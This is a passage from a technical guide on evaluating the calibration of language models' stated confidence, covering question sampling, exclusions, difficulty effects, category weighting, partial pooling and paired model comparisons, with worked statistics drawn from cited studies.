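| LifeEval, predicting age at death | 751 of 808 | 61% | 53% | +7 |
| SciQ, multiple-choice science | 995 of 1,000 | 91% | 96% | −5 |
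| SAT-EN, reading comprehension | 173 of 206 | 82% | 94% | −12 |

For the same eleven models, an evaluator would have reported 21 points of overconfidence using only the law and hallucination sets, but 9 points of underconfidence using only the science and reading sets.

The headline figures of 88% confidence and 79% accuracy are higher than the simple averages of these results, which are 81% and 72% with every question weighted equally, and 80% and 73% with every set weighted equally. The headline figures presumably use a different weighting. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 9 points in the headline figures and with questions weighted equally, but 7 points with sets weighted equally. None of these weightings reflects how often people ask models about law-school puzzles or the plots of reading passages.

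The average for the law test also doesn't describe any of the models. Four of them got more than 95% of the 86 questions right, with a mean confidence of 94%. The other seven got between 29% and 45% right, with a mean confidence of 78%, so they were overconfident by an average of 41 points. An evaluator therefore has to say which models a category is hard for, and a category that is hard now may be easy for next year's models.

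Difficulty doesn't explain all the differences in calibration between the sets. SciQ was slightly easier than the reading test but showed less underconfidence, and BoolQ was much easier than LifeEval but showed more overconfidence. The sets also differ in subject and answer format, so we can't tell from the table alone what caused these differences.

### How 230 questions became 86

Michael and colleagues dropped responses they couldn't parse, responses that gave every option a probability of zero, and 54 responses in which a model hedged with phrases such as "maybe". They then kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form. This makes comparisons between models fair, but it removes a question if even one of the eleven models gave no usable answer.

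Small failure rates therefore add up quickly across models. If failures were independent, a failure rate of just under 9% for each of 11 models would reduce 230 questions to 86, because 0.914¹¹ is about 0.37. With 86 questions, the 95% interval for one model's gap is about ±10 points when accuracy is near 40%, and probably wider because LSAT logic questions usually come in groups that share a set of rules.

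The missing questions may also differ from the ones that remain. Long puzzles are more likely to produce incomplete answers, so the remaining questions could be easier than the original set. Dropping hedged responses probably raises mean confidence, because those responses express doubt outside the requested format.

An evaluator can limit the effect of exclusions by testing the answer format on every model in a pilot and writing down in advance how to treat hedges, refusals and incomplete answers. The evaluator can also report each model's results both on all its usable answers and on the shared questions. If the two differ noticeably, the exclusions have affected the result.

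### Varying difficulty alone

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the subject or format. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model predicts the age at death and states the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. A narrower margin makes the question harder.

US life tables give the true probability for any prediction. If the model predicts age k and the margin is r years, the chance that it is right is

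p = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, summed over ages i from k − r to k + r

Here Sᵢ is the chance that the person survives to age i, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age.

| Margin | Mean confidence | True probability | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | +24.6 |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | −11.5 |

Between the hardest and easiest levels, the true probability rose by 82 percentage points and confidence by 46, so b in the earlier formula is about 0.56. If both changed linearly between the two levels, confidence would match accuracy at about 66%. LifeEval would therefore show overconfidence if most of its margins were narrow and underconfidence if most were wide.

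This is stronger evidence of a hard-easy effect than the comparison between question sets, because difficulty comes from the life tables instead of the models' observed accuracy. The same chance errors therefore can't affect both sides of the comparison. Random error near the ends of the scale could still contribute to the apparent effect.

Known probabilities also make a study more precise. With ordinary right-or-wrong scoring, if a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly, random variation in the outcomes alone gives its measured accuracy a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. LifeEval avoids this error because it compares confidence with the true probability. Evaluators could write similar questions about dice, card games or other events with known odds, although good results on them wouldn't show that a model is well calibrated on law or medicine.

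For each additional point of difficulty, measured as 100% minus the best achievable score, overconfidence rose by an average of 0.73 points in the six chat models and 0.17 points in the five models marketed as reasoning models. In Claude Haiku 3 it rose by 1.00 point, so the model's confidence hardly changed with difficulty.

Memorised life tables may explain part of that difference. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to check each response for signs of the tables. It found strong evidence in about 71% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the models whose confidence followed difficulty most closely. But it found such evidence in only 0.1% of responses from Claude Sonnet 3.7, another reasoning model, whose overconfidence rose by just 0.18 points per point of difficulty.

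The effect persisted in responses that showed no sign of the tables. But for three of the reasoning models, these responses covered only 35 to 45 questions per model, and a memorised table can influence a response without appearing in it.

### Define the population first

Juslin and colleagues' definition of a representative sample also works for language models. The evaluator first describes the population, then draws questions from it at random. "Medical questions" is too vague to sample from, but someone could compile a list of "English-language questions that users sent to this service in March and that have an answer a doctor can check". This description also makes clear that the result will not apply to the many real medical questions that have no checkable answer.

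Rare categories may need more questions than a random sample would provide. An evaluator can include extra questions from those categories and then weight the results by each category's share of the population:

overall gap = Σ wₖ × gapₖ

where wₖ is the population share of category k. In the example with hard and easy questions, a study with equal numbers of each would report a gap of zero. If 80% of real questions are easy, the weighted gap is 0.8 × (−15) + 0.2 × 15 = −9 points. Without known shares, an evaluator can report the categories separately but has no sound basis for an overall figure.

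### Spread the difficulty

A question set that is too easy can hide overconfidence. If a model gets 96% of the questions right, as on SciQ, its average overconfidence can't be more than 4 points, because confidence can't exceed 100%. An easy set also produces few wrong answers and may produce only a narrow range of confidences, which makes the shape of the calibration curve hard to estimate.

The evaluator should include questions from several levels of difficulty and check in an ungraded pilot that confidence varies. If the model's stated confidence is 95% on nearly everything, the evaluator should try a wider range of questions. If accuracy varies across those questions but confidence still doesn't, that is itself a finding, as with Claude Haiku 3 on LifeEval.

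Human judgement is a poor guide to difficulty, because some tasks that are hard for people are easy for models, and vice versa. Model accuracy in a separate pilot is a better guide, provided the pilot questions come from the same population as those in the main study and do not appear in it. Where possible, evaluators can vary one feature that affects difficulty, such as the margin in LifeEval or the number of steps in an arithmetic problem, and hold everything else fixed.

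### Questions with no knowable answer

Some evaluators add questions that nobody could answer except by guessing, to see whether a model's confidence falls to the level of chance, which is usually 25% on a question with four options. But the model's actual accuracy may differ from chance. If 65% of the correct answers in a true-or-false set are "false", a model that always answers "false" with 50% confidence will be right 65% of the time and look 15 points underconfident, although it doesn't know any individual answer.

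Showing with 80% power that accuracy is within 5 points of chance (25%) takes about 640 questions by the equivalence formula used earlier. Choosing the correct options with a random number generator takes far less work and puts accuracy at chance by design. The evaluator can then compare confidence with the known 25%, as LifeEval does with the life tables.

Every specific answer to an open-ended question about an invented person or event is wrong, so the correct confidence in such an answer is close to zero. The evaluator has to decide in advance how to score a model that points out the false premise or declines to answer.

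On HaluEval, the models rated supplied answers instead of answering the questions themselves. About half of these answers were deliberately false, and the prompt presented each one as the model's own. This design fixed accuracy at 52.12% for every model. A model that gave 52% confidence every time would look perfectly calibrated, so studies of this kind need to report resolution as well as calibration.

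Unanswerable questions also shift the overall gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model has no gap on 150 ordinary questions but states 60% confidence on 50 unanswerable four-option questions, where guessing gets about 25% right. Its gap across all 200 is almost 9 points, entirely because the evaluator included that category. Such questions are better reported separately.

### Keep the answer format constant

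The number of answer options determines both chance accuracy and the lowest sensible confidence in the chosen answer, which are each 50% with two options and 20% with five. If history questions are true-or-false and chemistry questions have five options, a difference in calibration between the two categories could come from the subject or the format.

Michael and colleagues' question sets have this problem. On BoolQ, models gave a single confidence in a true-or-false answer. On the multiple-choice sets, they gave a probability for every option, and the researchers rescaled these when they didn't add up to 100%. On HaluEval, models rated an answer without reasoning first, while on the other sets the researchers prompted them for reasoning.

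In studies of people, some format changes mattered much more than others. Gigerenzer and colleagues let about half the students in their second experiment use a scale from 0% to 100% instead of 50% to 100%. Overconfidence rose by only about 2 points on random city pairs and fell by about 2 points on general-knowledge questions. Asking students how many of their last 50 answers were right had a much larger effect. On the random pairs, their confidence in single answers was accurate, but they underestimated the number of correct answers by about 9 out of 50.

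Juslin and colleagues also report that people are considerably more overconfident when they give a range that should contain a numerical answer than when they choose between options. These effects may differ in size in language models, but they are a reason not to average results across question formats.

To study format, an evaluator can ask the same questions in two formats and compare the gap on each question. This separates the effect of format from the effect of subject, as long as the model answers each version in a fresh conversation.

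### Check whether the model has seen the questions

Public questions and their answers may be in a model's training data, which raises accuracy but may not raise confidence by the same amount. Michael and colleagues note that models are even more likely to have seen the answers to sets such as SciQ than the LifeEval tables. Some of the underconfidence on SciQ could therefore come from models memorising answers without becoming equally confident in them, although the study did not test this.

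Writing new questions after the model's training ended is the most reliable protection against memorisation. If that costs too much, an evaluator can rewrite some public questions with different names, numbers and correct answers, and check whether accuracy or the gap changes. Dropping only the questions that a model appears to have memorised is riskier, because it can change the mix of difficulty. On LifeEval, for example, keeping only the GPT-o3 responses that showed no signs of the life tables left 36 questions and lowered the model's average score from 54% to 42%.

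### Real use and deliberate traps

A random sample from real use can support a statement about what users experience, such as "the model is 4 points overconfident on the questions this service receives". However, it may provide little evidence about rare failures. If a type of question makes up 1% of requests, a sample of 200 will include two such questions on average and has a 13% chance of including none.

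A small evaluation can detect a specific failure by using a category of questions built to expose it. For example, fifty questions with false premises can establish that a model is seriously overconfident on such questions, or that a new version handles them better. The results can't be used to estimate how often users encounter the failure, and averaging them with results from ordinary questions gives a number that doesn't describe any real population of questions.

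Writing trap questions to a fixed recipe, such as "ask about a court case that does not exist", gives a result that applies to other questions of that kind. Selecting questions because the model got them wrong makes even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. If an evaluator keeps every question such a model answered wrongly and only half of those it answered correctly, accuracy on the remaining questions falls to 82% at a stated confidence of 90%, to 67% at 80%, and to 43% at 60%.

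Filtering questions based on one model's mistakes distorts comparisons, because that model will usually do worse than an equally good model that makes different mistakes. An evaluator can reasonably use failures from a pilot to decide what kinds of questions to write, as long as they then test the model on new questions of those kinds.

Many studies need both a random sample of questions, to estimate the overall calibration gap, and separate categories of questions, to test for suspected failures. Evaluators can leave those categories out of the average unless they know what share of real use each one represents.

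## Dividing the questions among categories and reading the results

Suppose an evaluator asks 50 questions in each of four subjects and finds these calibration gaps (mean confidence minus accuracy).

| Subject | Questions | Gap (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 50 | +12 | +1 to +23 |
| Law | 50 | +8 | −3 to +19 |
| Biology | 50 | −9 | −20 to +2 |
| Chemistry | 50 | −11 | −22 to 0 |
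| All four | 200 | 0 | −6 to +6 |

The intervals are based on a standard deviation of 0.41 for the difference between confidence and outcome in every subject, as in earlier examples. The bottom row applies only to these four subjects. The interval for the model's average gap over subjects in general, calculated from the same data, is about ±19 points.

### Four subjects or subjects in general

If a tutoring service covers just history, law, biology and chemistry, the evaluator only has to account for uncertainty from the choice of questions within each subject, which the ±6-point interval does. Anyone who wants to extend the result to geography or economics also has to treat the four subjects as a sample, and a very small one.

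Let τ be the standard deviation of the model's true gap from one category to another, and σ² the variance of the difference between confidence and outcome within a category. With C categories of m questions each, the variance of the average gap is

τ²/C + σ²/(C × m)

Adding questions to the existing categories shrinks only the second term. The table shows the intervals from 200 questions when τ is 0.10 (10 points) and σ² is 0.17.

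| Categories | Questions in each | Average over these categories (points) | Average over categories in general (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | ±5.7 | ±18 |
| 10 | 20 | ±5.7 | ±10 |
| 20 | 10 | ±5.7 | ±8 |
| 40 | 5 | ±5.7 | ±7 |

The last column uses the t distribution because a few categories give a poor estimate of how much they vary. The multiplier is 3.18 with four categories and 2.09 with 20, instead of 1.96. Even with unlimited questions, the interval with four categories would be ±16 points.

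The evaluator doesn't need to know τ to compute this interval. When every category has the same number of questions, each category's gap counts as one observation. The four gaps in the first table have a standard deviation of 11.7 points, so the interval is ±3.18 × 11.7/√4, or about ±19 points.

Resampling whole categories, as the cluster bootstrap does with passages, gives an interval of only about ±10 here. Anglin describes a more conservative version that also resamples the items within each group, but that would widen the interval only to about ±11. Neither method makes up for having only four categories.

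A new category usually costs more than a new question because someone has to define it and find an expert. The formula for the most economical number of runs per question also applies here, giving √((cost of a category/cost of a question) × σ²/τ²) questions per category. If a new category costs ten times as much as a new question, the result is about 13 questions per category.

All of this assumes that the evaluator drew the categories at random from a wider list, or at least in a way unrelated to the model's calibration. If the evaluator picked four subjects because they were easy to grade, they can't use any formula to extend the result to subjects that are hard to grade.

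Many benchmarks don't meet this condition. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, tested models on 387 kinds of task in 15 mobile apps they had built. Because they chose the apps deliberately, they treated them as fixed and resampled only within each app. In their simulations, resampling only the repeated attempts at a task gave 95% intervals that captured the true score 17% of the time. Resampling the app's data and appearance as well raised this to 56%, and resampling the tasks raised it to 95%. That last figure is for the average score over those 15 apps and doesn't extend to other apps.

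### Dividing 200 questions

Once the categories are fixed, the evaluator must choose how many questions to assign to each. Suppose a service receives four kinds of question, and a pilot suggests the following.

| Category | Share of use | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday facts | 50% | 93% | 95% | −2 | 0.22 |
| Science | 30% | 87% | 85% | +2 | 0.36 |
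| Law | 15% | 80% | 70% | +10 | 0.46 |
| Medicine | 5% | 77% | 55% | +22 | 0.50 |

If category k has share wₖ, standard deviation σₖ and nₖ questions, the variance of the use-weighted overall gap is Σ wₖ²σₖ²/nₖ. This variance is smallest when nₖ is proportional to wₖσₖ, a rule survey statisticians call Neyman allocation. The next table compares this rule with three others and lists the questions in the same order as above.

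| Rule | Questions | Overall gap (points) | Everyday facts (points) | Medicine (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 50, 50, 50, 50 | ±4.7 | ±6 | ±14 |
| In proportion to use | 100, 60, 30, 10 | ±4.5 | ±4 | ±31 |
| Neyman | 70, 69, 45, 16 | ±4.3 | ±5 | ±24 |
| In proportion to variance | 15, 40, 67, 78 | ±6.7 | ±11 | ±11 |

The first three rules give almost the same precision overall but very different precision for medicine, so equal numbers are a sensible default for a study that reports each category. The last rule gives every category the same nominal precision, but with 15 everyday questions the model has a 46% chance of getting them all right, in which case the usual standard error fails.

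A simple random sample can leave rare categories almost empty. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, drew 300 questions at random from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on future events. The questions fell into 13 categories, the largest being sports with 83 questions and the smallest science and technology with one. Six categories had fewer than ten questions.

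Nel lists social questions among Claude Opus 4.5's strongest categories, with 100% accuracy on three questions, and science among its weakest, with 0% on one question. The Wilson intervals for these scores, 44% to 100% and 0% to 79%, overlap widely.

The evidence on cryptocurrency is a little better. The model got 4 of 11 questions right, compared with 69% overall. A result that low would occur by chance in a single category about 2.5% of the time, but with 13 categories the chance of at least one such result could be as high as 28%. The result is also weak evidence about calibration. The Brier score on these questions was 0.24, close to the 0.25 of a forecaster who always gives 50%, so the model may have been unsure and given probabilities near 50%.

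### Weights change the headline figure

In the four-category service, weighting by use gives an overall gap of 0.5 × (−2) + 0.3 × 2 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 22, or about +2 points. Weighting the categories equally gives +8. Both figures are correct, but only the first describes the average user's experience. An evaluator who asks 50 questions in each category and averages all 200 answers gets +8, perhaps without intending to.

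*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, shows the same effect with accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47% of 1,257 coding questions right and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Averaging all the answers gives 78%, while averaging the two domain scores gives about 66%. Luettgau and colleagues call 78% an overestimate and prefer the lower figure, which is reasonable if coding and reasoning matter equally. For someone who mostly asks reasoning questions, a figure close to 78% is more useful.

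### Errors that cancel in the total

In the study of four school subjects, the average gap for the pooled answers is zero however they are binned. A reader who saw only that average might trust the model on history, where it appears to be 12 points overconfident.

Checking the four intervals one at a time is a weak way to find this problem, since only the one for history clearly excludes zero. A joint test combines them by dividing each gap by its standard error, squaring the results and adding them up. With a standard error of 5.8 points, the total is

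(12² + 8² + 9² + 11²)/5.8² ≈ 12.2

For a model with no gap in any category, the total follows a chi-square distribution with four degrees of freedom, whose 5% threshold is 9.5. The p-value is 0.016, which is fairly strong evidence of miscalibration in at least one category. But if the true gaps were 5 points in each category, two positive and two negative, the test would detect them only about a quarter of the time.

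The four gaps also give an estimate of τ, the standard deviation of the true gaps across subjects. The variance of the four gaps is 137 squared points, and chance within categories accounts for σ²/m, or about 34, of that. Subtracting it leaves 103, so the estimate of τ is about 10 points. But the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 43 points, so an estimate from four categories is very imprecise.

### Comparing two categories

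A claim that a model is more overconfident on history than on chemistry concerns a difference between two gaps, each with its own sampling error. To detect a difference of 5 points with 80% power, a study needs

m = 2 × (2.8 × 0.41/0.05)² ≈ 1,060

questions in each category. That is twice the 530 needed to detect a 5-point gap in a single category, and there are two categories to fill. With 50 questions in each, the study can reliably detect only differences of about 23 points.

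History and chemistry differ by 23 points, with an interval of ±16. A reader would probably notice this pair because it has the largest difference of the six possible pairs, so the interval needs to account for all six comparisons. The Bonferroni correction widens it to ±22, which only just excludes zero.

Some readers check instead whether the two separate intervals overlap. This test is too strict. With 50 questions in each category, the intervals don't separate until the gaps differ by 23 points, though a difference of just over 16 is significant. Overlap is not evidence that the categories are alike, either. Luettgau and colleagues say that two models perform equivalently if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one, a rule that is unreliable when one category is small. A category with ten questions has an interval of ±25 points, which can contain the interval of a much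 larger category even when their true gaps differ by 15. A claim of equivalence needs a tolerance fixed in advance.

### Many models and many categories

A study of 15 models in four categories produces 60 intervals. If each has exactly 95% coverage, on average three will miss the true gap. An evaluator who searches the results for intervals that exclude zero will probably find some even if every model is calibrated in every category.

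The misses also tend to occur together, because one unusually tricky set of history questions can make many of the 15 models look overconfident at once. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared the forecasting errors of three models from different companies on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. Part of that correlation arises because the models' errors on each question are measured against the same outcome.

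The most extreme category is especially likely to mislead. If a model has the same true gap in ten categories of 20 questions, the category with the highest measured gap will exceed the average by about 14 points by chance alone.

With 60 intervals, the Bonferroni multiplier is 3.34, which widens each category's interval from ±11 to ±19 points. For tests, Holm's method protects equally well against false alarms and detects at least as many real effects. The evaluator sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/60, the next with 0.05/59, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Ding applied Holm's method to a family of twelve correlation tests. As with bins, a result that the evaluator singles out before grading needs no correction, and the other 59 are then exploratory.

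### Eleven clinical specialties

In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) studied calibration by category on a larger scale. They gave ten open models 1,810 multiple-choice questions in 11 clinical specialties. Six common specialties, such as cardiology and pediatrics, had 145 questions each, and five less common ones had between 106 and 372. To compare specialties, they measured a model's confidence by how consistently it chose the same option over ten replies. They concluded that the reliability of a model's confidence depends on the specialty.

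That may well be true, but their measures make it hard to tell. They report the average of the Brier score and ten-bin ECE. The Brier score tends to make specialties with more mistakes look worse calibrated, and ECE has a higher noise floor in specialties with fewer questions. For a calibrated model with confidences spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, the noise floor would be about 0.05 in the specialty with 372 questions and nearly 0.10 in the one with 106.

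They also report that DeepSeek-R1-70B was more accurate than Llama-3.1-70B on pediatrics but worse calibrated, with a p-value of 0.05 for the difference in Brier scores. With ten models and 11 specialties, there are 495 such comparisons, and about 25 would have a p-value of 0.05 or lower by chance if no models differed.

The common and uncommon specialties come from different question sets, so nobody can separate the effect of the specialty from that of the source. Mistral-7B got 40% to 53% of questions right in the six common specialties and 70% to 79% in four of the five uncommon ones. Easier questions in the second set are a more likely explanation than the model knowing occupational therapy better than cardiology.

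Speech-language pathology clearly does differ from the other categories. All ten models got between 27% and 35% of its questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4.1, which Testoni and Calixto tested separately, got 31% there and at least 87% in every other specialty. When a strong model scores near chance in only one category, an evaluator should check the answer key before drawing conclusions about the subject.

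### Borrowing strength from other categories

With small categories, an evaluator seems to face a choice between noisy separate estimates and a single average that hides the differences. Partial pooling is a compromise that pulls each category's estimate towards the overall mean, and pulls harder when the category has few questions:

pooled gap = w × category gap + (1 − w) × overall mean, with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/m)

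For τ = 0.05, σ = 0.41 and m = 50, the weight w is 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.0034), or about 0.43. If the overall mean is zero, a measured gap of +12 points becomes +5. The weight is 0.13 with ten questions and 0.75 with 200.

If the assumed τ is right, the typical error of a category's estimate falls from 5.8 to 3.8 points, the same improvement as increasing the category from 50 questions to about 117. The largest gaps shrink by the most points, and chance is most likely to have exaggerated them. In the four-subject study, where the estimated τ is 10 points, the weight is 0.75 and the gap for history becomes +9.

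The method does badly when one category differs from the rest. Suppose a model's true gap is +25 points on law and close to zero elsewhere, and the evaluator uses a weight of 0.43. The pooled estimate for law will average about +11, with an interval of about ±7 that usually excludes the true gap. The ordinary estimate would average +25. This bias is a serious drawback in safety work, where the unusual category is often the reason for the study.

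Accuracy in the specialty study shows how large the error can be. DeepSeek-R1-70B got 31% right in speech-language pathology and 83% to 93% in the other ten specialties. Estimating τ from those ten gives about 2 points, and pooling would then raise the estimate for speech-language pathology from 31% to roughly 75%. Estimating τ from all 11 gives about 17 points. The pooled estimate is then a sensible 34%, but the weights for the other specialties rise to about 0.97, so pooling no longer improves their estimates.

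One remedy is to assume that the true gaps follow a distribution with heavier tails than the normal, such as a t distribution. The estimate for an extreme category can then stay close to its raw value, while the other estimates still move closer together. Publishing the raw gaps next to the pooled ones lets readers see where pooling has changed the result.

### HiBayES

Luettgau and colleagues provide software for partial pooling, mainly for evaluations with few data points. It fits a logistic regression in which each category's accuracy comes from a shared distribution, and estimates the spread of that distribution from the data. It outputs a range of plausible values for each category's accuracy and for the overall average.

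The user also has to supply a prior, a distribution that describes how much they expect categories to differ before seeing any data. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior puts about 95% of its probability on a standard deviation below 0.2 on the logit scale, which is about 3 percentage points at 80% accuracy. The two domains differ by 37 points, but with thousands of questions the data easily outweigh the prior.

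In a small study they might not. If the standard deviation between categories were 0.1 on the logit scale, the estimate for a category with 50 questions and accuracy near 80% would keep only about 7% of the category's observed difference from the mean. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the prior to check whether the prior is reasonable. An evaluator with small categories should also refit the model with a wider prior and report both results.

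They say that the method needs no correction for multiple comparisons because one model estimates everything at once. This is partly right, since pooling removes the exaggeration in the estimates for the most extreme categories if the prior and the shared distribution are correct. But about three of 60 intervals will still miss the true value, and the method doesn't guarantee protection against false alarms when the assumptions are wrong. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, a 2026 paper on another toolkit for small evaluations, accepts the case for Bayesian methods in small samples but uses conventional intervals and leaves a Bayesian version for future work.

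*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 ICML paper, compared HiBayES with the cluster bootstrap on multi-step tasks. The Bayesian models' estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap's. This stability is an advantage, but a strong prior also makes estimates stable, whether or not they are accurate.

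HiBayES models accuracy, so it doesn't estimate calibration gaps directly. An evaluator can adapt it by adding confidence to the regression, as in logistic recalibration with the slope fixed at 1:

logit P(correct) = aₖ + logit(confidence)

Here aₖ is the miscalibration in category k, and the model shrinks the estimates of aₖ towards their mean. As before, answers with a stated confidence of exactly 0% or 100% need separate treatment.

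### Five categories of forecasts

Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, whose outcomes were already known. On average, the models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points. This differs from the calibration gap, which concerns confidence in the model's own answer. If a model gives "yes" a 20% chance when it should give 10%, it overestimates "yes" but is underconfident in its own answer, "no".

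Across the five categories, the average bias of the three models ranged from 7 points on 109 geopolitical questions to 25 points on 24 technology questions. If results on the technology questions vary as much as those in the full set, the interval for technology is about ±16 points. A joint test of whether bias differs among the categories gives a p-value of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, so chance could easily explain the differences.

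Spiro then compared the models' biases with those of human forecasters. Across the five categories, the correlation was 0.87 for questions resolved before the launch of ChatGPT and −0.28 for those resolved afterwards. He suggests that the models inherited human biases from their training data, and warns that the later drop may be noise. Each category is one data point in these correlations, however many questions it contains. With only five points, the 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.99 for the earlier questions and from about −0.93 to 0.80 for the later ones.

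The early correlation may also be too high, because most of the questions used to measure the models' biases are the same early questions Spiro used to measure human bias. If unexpectedly few technology events happened, both the models and the people would appear to have overestimated the chance of such events.

The power analysis in the same paper concerns another quantity. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched, Spiro tested whether the human forecasts later moved towards the models' forecasts, after allowing for movement towards the truth. The estimated effect was 0.023 with a standard error of 0.025, and he calculates that the study had 23% power to detect an effect of that size. His standard error implies that 80% power would require about 1,300 questions. He says about 500 would be adequate, but that many would give only about 46% power.

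A calibration study with 179 questions gives an interval of ±6 points for the overall calibration gap if the differences between confidence and outcome have a standard deviation of 0.41. Splitting the questions evenly over five categories widens the interval to about ±13 points in each category. An evaluator can't determine from either interval alone how many questions a study needs.

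## Comparing models on the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, they share some of the error that comes from the choice of questions. An unusually tricky set can make both look overconfident. A paired comparison removes this shared error by comparing the models question by question.

1. For each question, compute each model's confidence minus its outcome. If there are several runs, average them first.
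2. Subtract model B's value from model A's.
3. Average these differences over all questions. The result is the difference between the two calibration gaps.
4. Bootstrap a 95% interval for this difference, as for a single model's gap, but keep both models' results for a question together.

The standard deviation of the differences, divided by √n, gives nearly the same interval without resampling. If the two models' values have standard deviations σA and σB and correlation ρ, the variance of a difference is

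σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB

Suppose that on the same 200 questions, model A is 9 points overconfident and model B is 3 points overconfident, and each model's per-question errors have a standard deviation of 0.41. If the two models' errors are uncorrelated, the difference in overconfidence is 6 ± 8 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the interval shrinks to 6 ± 5.7 points, which just excludes zero.

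| Correlation between the models' errors | Questions to detect a 5-point difference with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,060 |
| 0.5 | 530 |
| 0.8 | 210 |

For accuracy, Wang finds that the variance of a paired difference usually about equals that of one model's score, which implies a correlation near 0.5 between the two models' scores. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small open models on 1,497 exam questions, and its standard errors imply a correlation of roughly 0.4. The correlation for calibration gaps also depends on the models' confidences, so an evaluator has to estimate it from a pilot.

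In his example of detecting a 3-point difference in accuracy, Miller assumes a correlation of 0.5 and cuts the variance by a third, but his own formula cuts it by half. Correcting this error lowers the number of questions needed from 969 to about 730, or from 3,900 to about 3,600 with one right-or-wrong answer per question.

That second figure is so much larger because models share the difficulty of a question but not the random variation between answers. Repeated runs reduce that variation. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, the smallest significant difference is about 11 points without pairing and 8 points with it. Averaging many answers per problem as well reduces it to between 2 and 4 points.

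Kaplan checks the whole procedure by comparing two samples from the same model as if they came from different models. If the intervals exclude zero in much more than 5% of these comparisons, they are too narrow.

A difference between gaps does not always show which model is better calibrated. If one model is 5 points overconfident and the other 5 points underconfident, their gaps differ by 10 points but are equally far from zero.

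### Why ECE is harder to compare

Expected calibration error (ECE) is an average over bins, so an evaluator can't calculate it for each question and subtract one model's value from the other's. A question's contribution depends on the other answers in its bin, and the same question often falls into different bins for the two models.

The models also differ in their noise floor, the ECE that chance alone would produce. Suppose two perfectly calibrated models answer 200 questions, one with confidences close to 0.95 and the other close to 0.70. With ten bins of 20 answers, their ECEs average about 0.036 and 0.080. The second model looks more than twice as badly calibrated, although neither has any true calibration error. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) warns that this bias depends on accuracy, so changing the bin size can reverse conclusions about whether more accurate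 models are better calibrated.

The corrected squared error, which subtracts the average contribution of chance, is a better basis for comparison.

1. Fix each model's bins before grading.
2. Compute the corrected squared error for each model and take the difference.
3. Resample the questions, keeping both models' answers together, and recompute the difference several thousand times.
4. Take the standard deviation of the resampled differences. The interval is the original difference plus and minus 1.96 times this number.

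A percentile interval would be off-centre here because resampling adds chance error to both models, and more to the one with the higher noise floor.

When both models are close to perfect calibration, the resampled differences have on average about three times the variance they should, so the interval is usually too wide. Even an ideal interval would have little power with 200 questions. If two perfectly calibrated models have unrelated errors and confidences spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, and the answers are grouped into ten bins, differences of up to about 0.011 are normal by chance. That is as large as the difference between a perfectly calibrated model and one with a root-mean-square calibration error of 11 percentage points.

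A permutation test, which randomly swaps the two models' answers to each question, avoids this calculation but tests the stricter claim that the models are interchangeable. If one model is more accurate, the test can show a significant difference in ECE even when both are perfectly calibrated.

### When one model is more accurate

Models tend to be more overconfident on questions they find hard, so a weaker model can look worse calibrated just because it finds more of the questions hard. Suppose two models answer 100 questions at each of three levels of difficulty.

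| Level | Model A: confidence, accuracy | A's gap (points) | Model B: confidence, accuracy | B's gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 85%, 90% | −5 | 80%, 80% | 0 |
| Medium | 80%, 80% | 0 | 70%, 60% | +10 |
| Hard | 70%, 60% | +10 | 60%, 40% | +20 |
| All | 78%, 77% | +2 | 70%, 60% | +10 |

Model B is 8 points more overconfident on the same questions, but the two models are equally overconfident wherever they have the same accuracy. Both are calibrated where they get 80% right, and both are 10 points overconfident where they get 60% right. The 8-point difference matters to someone choosing a model to answer these questions. A researcher who wants to know whether B is worse calibrated for reasons other than its lower accuracy should compare the models at equal accuracy, where they do not differ.

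Matching on accuracy loses the pairing because it compares A's hard questions with B's medium ones. With 100 questions at each level, the comparison's interval is about ±14 points.

To match models on accuracy, the evaluator should measure accuracy on one half of the questions and the gap on the other, as in the studies of the hard-easy effect. The evaluator should estimate accuracy separately for each model, because a category can be easy for one model and hard for another, as the law-school puzzles were in Michael and colleagues' study.

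Brier scores mostly rank models by accuracy unless the evaluator adjusts for it. With many models, an evaluator can fit a line that predicts the Brier score from accuracy and see which models score better than the line predicts. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* does this for image classifiers.

### A model that always states its average accuracy

Many papers call the Brier score's miscalibration term "reliability", although a lower value is better. Reporting it alongside resolution (how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones) shows when a model appears well calibrated because it gives every answer the same confidence.

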